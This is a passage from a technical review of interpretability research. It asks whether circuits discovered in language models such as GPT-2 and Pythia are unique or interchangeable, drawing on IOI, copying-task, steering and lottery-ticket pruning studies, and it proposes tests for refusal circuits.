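The path suggests how such a small circuit can perform the task. A head's query and key inputs determine which words it attends to, and its value input determines what it copies from them. The three-edge circuit supplies only the value input, so nothing distinguishes one position from another. The head should therefore attend equally to every word, and "John", which occurs twice, should count double. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. It would lower "John" more than "Mary" and leave "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names and bypasses most of the machinery that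 determines attention in the full model.

Deleting any one of the same three edges from the otherwise intact model leaves accuracy between 99.8% and 99.9%. Deleting any two lowers it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and deleting all three lowers it to 31.2%. With two or more deleted, accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model is systematically choosing the repeated name.

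A single chain would not behave this way, because cutting one link breaks it. The edges must also contribute through other routes. Even so, the size of the drop is hard to explain. The second and third edges belong to one head, so deleting the pair removes less than the whole head, yet it causes a 68-point drop. Earlier work on IOI gives no reason to expect that from a head that works against the right answer. The result needs to be replicated before other conclusions rely heavily on it.

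Taken at face value, the evidence rules out a core of individually indispensable edges but supports a core of three edges that are indispensable as a set. Removing all three from the penalised circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the researchers excluded them from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the core is an artefact of pooling two kinds of sentence. In ABBA sentences the repeated name comes second in the opening pair ("Jason and Dustin … Dustin gave it to"), and in BABA sentences it comes first ("Brian and Justin … Brian said to"). When they searched each kind separately with the three edges banned, they again found circuits that performed well with under 3.5% of the edges.

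Splitting the task weakens this evidence because it also makes the task easier. In ABBA sentences the answer is always the first name mentioned, and in BABA sentences it is always the second. A circuit for either half can therefore succeed using word order alone, without detecting which name is repeated. The experiment shows that such circuits can work without the core. It remains unknown whether any circuit without the core can identify the indirect object in both kinds of sentence, but the failed search on the pooled task suggests that such a circuit is at least hard to find.

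Independent evidence supports the broader worry about pooling. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes running EAP-IG separately on variants of the same task, including IOI with three people instead of two. A circuit found on one variant was faithful on the other in fewer than half of the pairs of variants, so one task name can evidently cover several mechanisms. But if the model uses different mechanisms for different sentences, some of the variety among circuits comes from how researchers define the task, and each mechanism could still be unique.

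On balance, the three-edge result is more evidence for a shared core in the pooled task than against one. But the core is very small, and most of each circuit lies outside it. In an IOI circuit of a thousand edges, most would still be edges that another search would have left out.

### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount s_e to the model's output scores, regardless of which other edges are on. The output of a circuit C is then a constant plus the sum

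S(C) = Σ s_e over the edges in C.

Different collections of numbers can have the same sum, as 1 + 6 and 3 + 4 do, and the number of possible collections grows very quickly with the number of edges. The proof turns this into a guarantee in three steps:

1. Divide the range of every output score into bins of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than combinations of bins, at least two circuits must land in the same combination, and their scores then differ by at most δ.
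2. If one combination holds more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one of them, it contains two circuits with low overlap.
3. Suppose the full model scores its chosen answer at least γ above every alternative. A circuit whose scores all lie within γ/2 of the full model's must then give the same answer.

The theorem is weaker than this outline suggests. It assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with nearly equal sums exist, and derives the two faithful circuits from them. The binning steps are meant to supply such a pair, but they do so only under certain numerical conditions.

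In GPT-2 small, circuits do not outnumber the possible score combinations. The proof counts one edge per attention head and MLP block, giving 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. A test set of 100 IOI prompts has at least 200 relevant scores, one for each name in each prompt. Even with only two bins per score, there would be 2^200 combinations. Counting all 32,491 edges does not fix this for a realistic test set. There are about 2^6,400 circuits of 1,000 edges, but 1,000 prompts with two scores each give roughly 2^21,900 combinations if a single edge can shift a score by δ. Matching circuits may still exist, but the counting argument does not guarantee them.

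A second gap is that two circuits with equal sums agree with each other but could both be useless if they don't agree with the model. The proof excludes this by assuming that every circuit's scores stay within δ of the full model's, with δ below γ/2. By the third step, that assumption already makes each circuit faithful in the paper's sense of preserving accuracy. It is also doubtful that contributions are fixed here, since these circuits switch off about 97% of the edges and the remaining parts receive very different inputs. The theorem gives a useful intuition for why many circuits might exist, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

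### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had already seen redundancy in a language model when they knocked out the main name movers and backup ones took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays.

They measured two effects of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer itself contributes to the predicted word's score while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also disrupts whatever depends on it. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower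 the predicted word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

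Chen and colleagues describe their alternative circuits as present and active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which are largely idle until something breaks. This matters because if the alternatives became active only after damage, the intact model could still have one mechanism and some spares.

However, their main test cannot settle this. To show that circuit B works, they set about 96% of the edges to zero, which disrupts the model far more than the ablations that trigger self-repair. B's success shows that its edges can perform the task under those conditions, but not that they do so when the whole model runs. The direct effects that McGrath and colleagues measured would be a better guide, because they describe each part's contribution before any ablation.

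Better evidence of parallel mechanisms in an intact model comes from 2024 work on Llama-2 7B, cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In that work, several pathways wrote the answer at the same time while the model reasoned step by step. So some models run redundant pathways, but it is still unclear whether the low-overlap IOI circuits are an example.

### Counting every circuit in small networks

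None of these searches rules out the possibility that a better optimiser would find the same circuit every time. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided the need for an optimiser by using networks small enough to test every circuit.

Their first example network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They ran each possible circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. Each circuit had 536 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

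They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its intermediate steps. They copied a neuron's value from one input into a run on another and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicts. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. This causal test is stricter than checking whether a circuit reproduces the output, but it still did not identify a single algorithm or location.

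As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped every circuit that left out less than 30% of the network.

Training networks with hidden layers of three neurons on more logic gates at once significantly reduced the number of interpretations, up to four gates. Beyond that, the change was no longer significant. Méloux and colleagues had expected the reduction, since a network that must do more with the same neurons has less room for alternative solutions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

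For a larger case, they trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and enumerated the circuits in its last few layers only, finding 3,209. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of these, so if the full network has a working circuit, it has at least that many.

These counts show that even an exhaustive search for circuits that reproduce the output does not identify a unique one. They are much weaker evidence of how different the circuits are, because each connection that makes no difference doubles the number of perfect circuits, although all of these may share the same working parts. The test also checks only whether a circuit is sufficient to reproduce the output. Requiring that the rest of the network fail to do so on its own would exclude some of the 85. Preferring the sparsest circuit would shorten the list further, but Méloux and colleagues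 found that this still left more than one explanation, and they question why one extra node should disqualify an otherwise valid account.

Extrapolating from these networks to a chat model is hard. A chat model has vastly more components, which should increase the number of circuits, but it also learns far more than six tasks with the same weights, which may reduce it. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in larger models but argue that anyone who expects this should have to show why. The IOI circuits suggest that it has not disappeared in GPT-2 small, at least for circuits that only have to choose the right one of two names.

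## The view that different circuits can describe one mechanism

Two circuits can share few edges and still compute an answer in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this possibility experimentally and concludes that a discovery method samples from a large set of interchangeable circuits that all describe the same computation. The paper agrees with Chen and colleagues that a discovered circuit is rarely the only one that passes, but disagrees with them about the edges on which two circuits differ, which it describes as mostly by-products of the search. Its circuits come from ACDC, the greedy removal method, so the results apply to learned masks only by analogy.

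### One copying task with rare and common words

Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target. This rule applies to any words, so the researchers could vary them without changing the task. They sorted words by their frequency in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia language models, and drew prompts from four frequency bands. A control condition mixes all four bands in their natural proportions. Because rare words tend to be longer, they also matched word lengths across the bands.

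They searched five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and repeated every search on three independent draws of words, producing 75 circuits in total. ACDC used interchange ablation. In the altered input, random words replace the five repeated words, so the prompt no longer contains a pattern to continue.

The circuits do well on the usual tests. In the four larger models, each circuit keeps at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing it leaves at most one correct answer in 225. Pythia-70M is a poor test case because the full model gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right, depending on the band.

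In the table, chance overlap is calculated from the density, and the accuracies are averages over all of a model's circuits.

| Model | Density | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Chance overlap | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 92% | 90% |
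| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency explains very little of the variation between circuits. Two searches on the same frequency band with fresh words find circuits that differ almost as much as circuits from different bands. The difference in overlap is statistically reliable but amounts to only 8 to 55 edges in circuits of roughly 400 to 3,600 edges.

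The circuits also overlap far more than random ones would. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between bands is about 26 times chance, compared with about 12 times for the IOI masks that Chen and colleagues trained from different seeds without an overlap penalty. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that the copying circuits differ from one another less than the IOI masks do.

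### Whether the differing edges do different work

If a circuit found on rare words were specialised for them, it should do worse on common ones. On average, the circuits lose only one to three points outside their own frequency band. The gap is larger in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two higher-frequency bands score 71.7% on the two lower ones, while circuits from the lower bands score 92.1% on the higher ones. The lower-band circuits are not specialised by this test, since they do at least as well on the higher-band words as the higher-band circuits do, at about 91%. This is probably because the lower-band circuits are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges.

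A second test adds edges to a core. The strict core consists of the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. The researchers added one band's remaining edges to it and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band itself.

A value near 100% means that the added edges help every band equally. The values range from 81% in Pythia-70M to 97% in Pythia-1.4B, where the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

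*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the added edges as specific to one band, but its results make this doubtful. In all five models, the gain from adding them equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, to three decimal places. Yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition close almost none of this gap. The test therefore seems to have added everything outside the strict core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share. Broad transfer is much less surprising for such a set. The whole-circuit accuracies in the table do not depend on which edges the test added and are the better evidence.

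The edges still help their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. The paper attributes this advantage to interchange ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation cuts circuit accuracy in the three largest models to below 1%, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but not statistically significant. A small part of the computation could still depend on word frequency.

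### The shared core

On its own, the strict core reaches 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M, and this share falls as models get larger, to 14% in Pythia-1.4B. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

Redundancy can explain why the two cores perform so differently. Suppose one step of the computation can use any of three edges, and each search keeps one or two of them. The five searches may then have none of these edges in common, so the strict core lacks the step and fails. A majority rule is more likely to keep at least one of the three. This is a reason to distrust strict intersections, including the one from which Chen and colleagues extracted their three-edge circuit.

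The core also contains a known mechanism. In many language models, one kind of attention head records which word came before each word. A second kind, the induction head, uses this record to find where the current pattern occurred earlier and copies the word that followed. Both kinds are overrepresented in the strict core, which in Pythia-1.4B includes all 25 heads that show the induction pattern. This is better evidence for a single mechanism than accuracy alone, because it identifies the steps the circuits share.

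By contrast, the edges found in only one condition look like borderline choices. Only 1% to 2% of them recur in all three draws, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges in the strict core. The researchers also ranked all edges with EAP-IG, the attribution method, and found that 59% to 84% of the single-condition edges would miss the cut-off for circuits of the same size.

The majority core is less fixed than its name suggests, since each band's circuit contains its own selection of the majority edges. In Pythia-1.4B, these selections overlap by 0.66, well above the 0.37 for whole circuits, but the bands still differ on many of these edges.

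The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". The majority core again recovered an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy, and the strict core did much worse. So the result is not limited to copying random words, though both tasks are simple and all the models belong to one family.

### Keeping single edges or whole components

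These results depend on what "keeping a circuit" means. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges that the search selected carry their normal signal. In source-level evaluation, if a component is the source of even one selected edge, all of its outgoing edges carry their normal signal, including those that the search removed.

In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scores 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 points. The smallest difference, in Pythia-70M, is 22 points. The differences are large because the strict core touches between 48% and 91% of the nodes in the circuits, and source-level evaluation restores many connections from those nodes. The edge-level scores show that the strict core lacks connections that the separate circuits supply in different ways. A researcher who used only source-level scores would miss this and conclude that the five conditions share one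 nearly complete circuit.

*SafeSeek* switches whole attention heads and neurons on or off, so its scores resemble source-level scores. This suits claims about which components matter, but it does not show which connections between them carry the refusal. Two masks could contain nearly the same components while the computation takes different routes through them.

### Interchange tests and a control with two mechanisms

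Internal states could differ even when accuracy is similar, so the researchers also swapped states between prompts. They ran the full model on a prompt from one band, copied the residual stream at the final word position, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. If the bands use the same internal format, the second run should give the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

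This test is weaker than it sounds. The swap took place at the layer where it worked best, which was late in every model, and it never worked in the earliest layers. By that point the model may have already identified the answer, in which case two different mechanisms would pass if they wrote their answers in the same format. The swaps also used the full model, so they do not compare the internal states of two low-overlap circuits.

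To check that their test could detect a difference between mechanisms, the researchers built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt selects a rule. Under one rule, the model copies a word from the prompt. Under the other, it ignores everything after the first token except a query word, and looks up the answer in a table it memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads destroyed copying but spared table lookup, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

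In those six models, the same procedure clearly separated the two rules. Repeated searches for one rule gave circuits that overlapped by 0.79, but circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of their size. A circuit for one rule scored 58% on the other, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

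The control shows that the tests can detect mechanisms that compute different things, but the dispute with Chen and colleagues is about separate mechanisms that compute the same thing. If a model contained two independent copying mechanisms, a circuit for either would copy rare and common words equally well, and the transfer test would find no difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its evidence cannot rule out several parallel pathways, but it does establish that different edges are not enough to infer different mechanisms.

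### Steering vectors that agree more than their circuits

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in behaviours closer to safety, namely toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, linking features in successive layers that are active together and point in similar directions. At each layer, they average the directions of the circuit's features into a steering vector, which they add to the model's internal activity to reduce the behaviour.

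They built circuits for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, from two random samples of example prompts. The edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were much more similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and the effect on behaviour barely changed between samples.

Saadatinia and colleagues point out that averaging makes this expected. As a rough estimate, if the features in a layer pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine between two averages would about equal the fraction of features the circuits share. The circuits' features overlap by 0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for sycophancy, so the shared fractions are about 0.93 and 0.77. The shared features are therefore enough to explain the toxicity result. For sycophancy, the cosine of 0.97 is well above 0.77, which suggests that the features that changed between draws were replaced by others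 pointing in much the same direction.

That gives some support to the idea that different circuits can describe one mechanism, but it comes from only two draws on one model. Also, when the researchers kept the sycophantic prompts and replaced only the contrasting ones with a fresh draw of the same kind, the cosine fell to 0.45 and most of the steering effect disappeared.

### Searching again after removing the circuit

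If a model has several separate mechanisms for a task, removing one and searching again should reveal another. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle tried this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), using GPT-2 small and three models with three to four billion parameters. The task is to predict whether a living agent or an inanimate cause comes next. For example, a word like "engineer" should follow "The bridge was inspected by the", and a word like "storm" should follow "The bridge was flooded by the".

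They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the model's responses to two such prompts. These circuits contained between 1.7% and about 13% of the edges. When they removed the whole circuit and searched again, the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference, compared with between 1.6% and 5.6% when they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges.

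This seems to be strong evidence against a second mechanism. Attribution underrates duplicated paths, so removing the first circuit should make a second easier to find. But Punzo and colleagues caution that finding a backup could require a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges. There are two further reasons to think a learned mask might find something their search missed.

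A mask can switch off edges that interfere with one another. Removing the top 20 edges left the rest of the model with only 1.4% to 5.6% of the original difference, so the second search could succeed only if part of what remained worked better than all of it. This happened with Chen and colleagues' second IOI circuit. An attribution search can also miss circuits that exist. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy.

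The other reason is that the search banned every removed edge. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the verb, so information about the difference must enter through edges from the input. One of these, the connection to the first MLP block, was among the most important edges in the circuits. Banning the main entry points could block every other circuit, even one that processed the verb quite differently afterwards. In every low-overlap pair that Chen and colleagues found, the two circuits share some edges.

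A learned mask might therefore find a second animacy circuit, most plausibly one that reuses some of the top 20 edges. The existing result shows that the models depend on a small set of connections for this task, but it gives much less evidence about whether the processing after those connections is unique.

### Tests that would decide the question for refusal

Refusal circuits also differ between searches, with an average overlap of 26% in *SafeEvo*. Low overlap alone cannot show whether they are separate mechanisms or different samples of one mechanism, so the next step would be to compare what they do. The two views predict different results on most of the following tests, where A and B are two low-overlap refusal masks for the same model.

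| Test | One mechanism | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other | Both work | Both may work |
| Keep only the components found in most of many such masks | The core works | The core fails |
| Delete that core from A and from B | Both fail | At least one still works |
| Insert intermediate signals from A into B | B's answer follows A's prompt | B's answer does not change |

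Transfer is the easiest test to run but the least decisive, because success fits both views. Failure would mean that the circuits handle different kinds of request. All four tests need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a circuit that refuses everything would otherwise transfer perfectly.

The core test is more informative if the masks come from many searches, and defining the core as the components found in most masks is fairer than requiring them to appear in every mask. The result should be compared with results for random sets of components of the same size as the core, from the same layers. If the core works and the components outside it can replace one another, that would favour one mechanism. If A and B each still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones without the core, that would be much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than any overlap score.

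For the interchange test, a researcher would run A on a harmful prompt and B on a harmless one, then insert into B what A's components have written to the residual stream up to a middle layer. B should refuse if both circuits represent harmfulness in the same way. Copying the entire residual stream would confound the test, because it also carries information about the harmful prompt's words, which B could use to compute the answer by its own route. A swap close to the output would have the same weakness as the swap in the copying experiment.

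As with the IOI circuits, two separate refusal circuits might not both be active in the intact model. To test this, researchers could start by removing circuit A alone, circuit B alone and then both from the full model. If the model still refuses after either removal alone but not after both, it has two pathways that can each support refusal. Measuring each pathway's direct effect in the intact model would then show whether one is only a backup.

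## What research on pruning found about whether masks are unique

Pruning removes weights from a neural network, usually to reduce the compute needed to run it. Pruning researchers compared masks from repeated runs years before *SafeSeek* searched for refusal circuits, and in one study two masks for the same task overlapped barely more than random ones. This is stronger evidence against uniqueness than the circuit experiments provide, since circuits for the same task overlap well above chance. But it may not apply to circuits, because pruning researchers usually retrain the network after masking it. Retraining can make up for a poor choice of weights, while a circuit has to work with the weights as they are.

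### The lottery ticket procedure

Much of this work starts from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, break their procedure into steps:

1. Give a network random weights and train it to completion.
2. Rank the weights in each layer by their size after training, and keep the largest.
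3. Rewind the kept weights to their values before training.
4. Set all other weights to zero and freeze them there.
5. Retrain what remains, and repeat from step 2 to prune further.

A retrained subnetwork is called a "winning ticket" if it matches the accuracy of the full network. The pruning mask is supposed to identify a part of the random starting network that can learn the task alone, whereas a circuit mask is supposed to identify what a trained model already does.

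The lottery ticket hypothesis states only that a winning ticket exists, so there could be many. Early results suggested that each ticket depended on its original starting weights. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but gave the remaining weights new random values, the subnetwork trained poorly. Zhou and colleagues later found that the exact values mattered little. They could set every remaining weight in a layer to the same size and still get good results, as long as each weight kept its original sign.

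### Five runs from each starting point

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested directly whether masks are unique. They trained a small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a deeper network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. In each case they drew five sets of initial weights and ran the whole procedure five times from each set, which produced 50 pairs of masks with the same initial weights. Runs from the same set differed only in the randomness of training, such as the sampling of images into batches.

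The researchers measured overlap as the share of one mask's weights that the other mask also keeps. For random masks, this share equals the density. The table gives the range across the inner layers. "Partly fixed" means that they removed some of the randomness from training.

| Network and data | Chance | Ordinary training | Randomness partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 5–15% | 30–60% |
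| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0–12% | 5–45% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 0–7% | 2.5–25% |

The paper's text and captions give different figures for how much the researchers had pruned these networks. The chance values imply masks that keep about 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the weights. At these densities the small networks had lost some accuracy, so not all of these masks were winning tickets in the strict sense. But masks that kept half of the weights, where accuracy was still near its best, also had about half of those weights in common, as random masks would.

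As a group, the five masks from one starting point overlapped only a little more than random masks would. If five random masks each keep half of the weights, 6.3% of each mask's weights should appear in all five, and 3.1% of the network's weights should appear in none. In the observed masks, about 7% to 10% of each mask's weights appeared in all five, and about 2% to 3% of the network's weights appeared in none.

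When some of the randomness was fixed, the overlap between masks rose well above chance. It also rose between networks trained on different data. In the fourth layer, the overlap between masks for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, exceeded the chance level of about 5%. Some of the agreement therefore came from shared random choices rather than the task. Two circuit searches that share a seed may likewise agree for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanism.

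*Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes a similar experiment in which only the order of the training data changed between runs. The masks again differed. According to the paper, this is a sign that there may be no single best mask.

### When two training runs lead to compatible masks

An explanation for these differences comes from work on where training ends up. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions:

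W(α) = α·W₁ + (1 − α)·W₂, for α between 0 and 1.

If the error stays flat along this line, both runs have reached the same minimum. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. The researchers measured the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints, and called a network stable if the barrier was below two percentage points.

Only the smallest network, a digit classifier, was stable from its initial weights. For the larger networks, the error halfway between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. These networks all became stable early in training, after 3% of the steps for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

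Lottery tickets also reached full accuracy only when they were stable. A ResNet-20 ticket with its weights rewound to the start of training ended 3.2 points below the full network and did no better than a random mask of the same density. Rewinding the weights to a point shortly after the start made the tickets stable, and they then matched the full network.

Grosse and Backes rewound networks to the start of training, where small differences in data order can lead to a different minimum. Different weights then end up large, so a mask that keeps the largest weights changes too. This helps explain the chance-level overlaps between masks.

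Masks can also differ because neurons have no fixed order. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same function. Two masks could therefore describe the same structure but share almost no positions. Grosse and Backes ruled this out because no two of their tickets gave identical outputs, but that excludes only exact copies. Two networks with the same structure and slightly different weights would also give different outputs.

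Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested whether a mask from one network could be used to train another. They trained networks A and B from different initial weights and matched each neuron in A to the neuron in B with the most similar activity. They then reordered A's mask to fit B and retrained B with it, starting from weights saved early in B's first training run. The masks kept 10% of the weights.

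| Mask and network | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Wider ResNet20, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| A's mask on A (the lottery ticket) | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| A's mask on B, reordered | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| A's mask on B, unchanged | 88.7% | 71.1% |

Reordering recovers about 28% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100, so part of the apparent disagreement between masks is only a difference in ordering. Imperfect matching may explain part of the remaining gap, because finding the best reordering is computationally intractable and the researchers used an approximation. The gap shrank in wider networks, where the matching works better.

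### Shuffling the mask within a layer

Scrambling a mask is a more direct way to test whether it matters exactly which weights it keeps. In *layerwise rearranging*, the researcher keeps the number of surviving weights in each layer but picks their positions at random. If accuracy doesn't change, the mask contains no useful information beyond how much to prune each layer. A huge number of masks are then equally good, because a layer of 1,000 weights with 100 survivors has about 10^140 possible arrangements.

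Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found this for lottery tickets rewound to their initial weights and for two methods that prune before any training. Accuracy did not fall even when they chose masks using scrambled images with random labels, then trained the subnetworks on the real data. They also pruned at random, using a simple formula that mostly keeps a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers. A ResNet32 pruned this way to 10% of its weights reached 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% for the lottery ticket and 94.6% for the full network.

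Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, independently reached the same conclusion for four methods that prune before training, including on ImageNet. They also inverted each method's ranking, keeping the weights it rated least important. This lowered accuracy for three of the methods but not for the fourth, GraSP, whose ranking is supposed to measure which weights help the network learn. A mask's good results are therefore weak evidence for the theory behind the score that produced it. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer the partial explanation that shuffling barely changed the distribution of the surviving weight values.

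The results differ once the weights have learned something. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling lowered accuracy for masks based on the size of the trained weights. The start-of-training methods also became more sensitive to shuffling the later they were used. Su and colleagues kept the trained weights instead of rewinding them, and their ResNet32 reached 94.1% accuracy at a density of 10%. When they shuffled the values of the surviving weights within each layer, accuracy dropped to 92.4%, about the same as the rewound ticket's.

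Learned masks also perform worse when shuffled. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a method that learns a probability of keeping each weight. On ResNet-20, its masks outperformed shuffled and inverted versions of themselves, especially at low densities. Different pruning methods kept similar fractions of each layer, so the paper attributes the advantage to the individual weights the method selects. This is the pruning result closest to a circuit search, although the subnetwork is still trained after the mask is chosen.

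### Good, random and bad parts of BERT

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) shows most clearly how much retraining repairs. BERT is an early transformer language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned it on nine language tasks, with five random seeds per task. They ranked heads and MLP blocks by an attribution score and removed the lowest-ranked for as long as performance stayed above 90% of the full model's. In a separate experiment, they removed individual weights in order of size.

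They called the components that survived pruning the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they drew a random subnetwork of the same size and built a "bad" one from the removed components, adding random surviving components when too few had been removed. They tested each subnetwork as it was, then reset it to BERT's pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and on QNLI, where it judges whether a sentence answers a question.

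| Subnetwork | Heads and blocks, MNLI | Heads and blocks, QNLI | Single weights, MNLI | Single weights, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 76% → 80% | 83% → 89% | 78% → 84% | 84% → 91% |
| Random | 64% → 79% | 69% → 84% | 33% → 76% | 51% → 81% |
| Bad | 60% → 80% | 63% → 77% | 32% → 62% | 51% → 61% |

The full model scores 84% on MNLI and 92% on QNLI, compared with 35% and 51% for always giving the most common answer. By these standards, a random mask over single weights is useless before retraining, but retraining recovers most of the lost accuracy. A researcher who saw only the retrained scores would greatly overestimate how many masks preserve what the model had learned.

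When masks cover whole heads and MLP blocks, performance depends less on which components are kept. On MNLI, the random subnetwork keeps about 70% of the good one's advantage over always giving the most common answer. This is without any retraining that could repair the subnetwork, so the model must be redundant at the level of whole heads and blocks. But most of these subnetworks contain over half of the model, so the random and bad ones inevitably share many components with the good one. The scores also vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 19 points for the random subnetworks on MNLI.

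The good subnetworks were not stable. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement across the five seeds on which heads to keep. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32 on every task. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, since each seed also produced a slightly different fine-tuned model. Prasanna and colleagues point to another cause, which is that most heads had similarly low scores at any stage, and removing one would have done about as little harm as removing another.

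They also tested the components that survived under all five seeds, which for most tasks made up 10% to 26% of the model's weights. On MNLI, this common core scored 34% before retraining, no better than always giving the most common answer. After retraining, it scored 76%, but an equally large set of the components least likely to survive scored 77%. On QNLI, the common core did much better after retraining, at 83% compared with 57%. The failure before retraining resembles that of the strict core in the copying experiments.

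A mask that works for one task may also work for others. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports that masks found on BERT's pretraining task, filling in missing words, were winning tickets on five of ten other tasks.

### Masks over untrained networks

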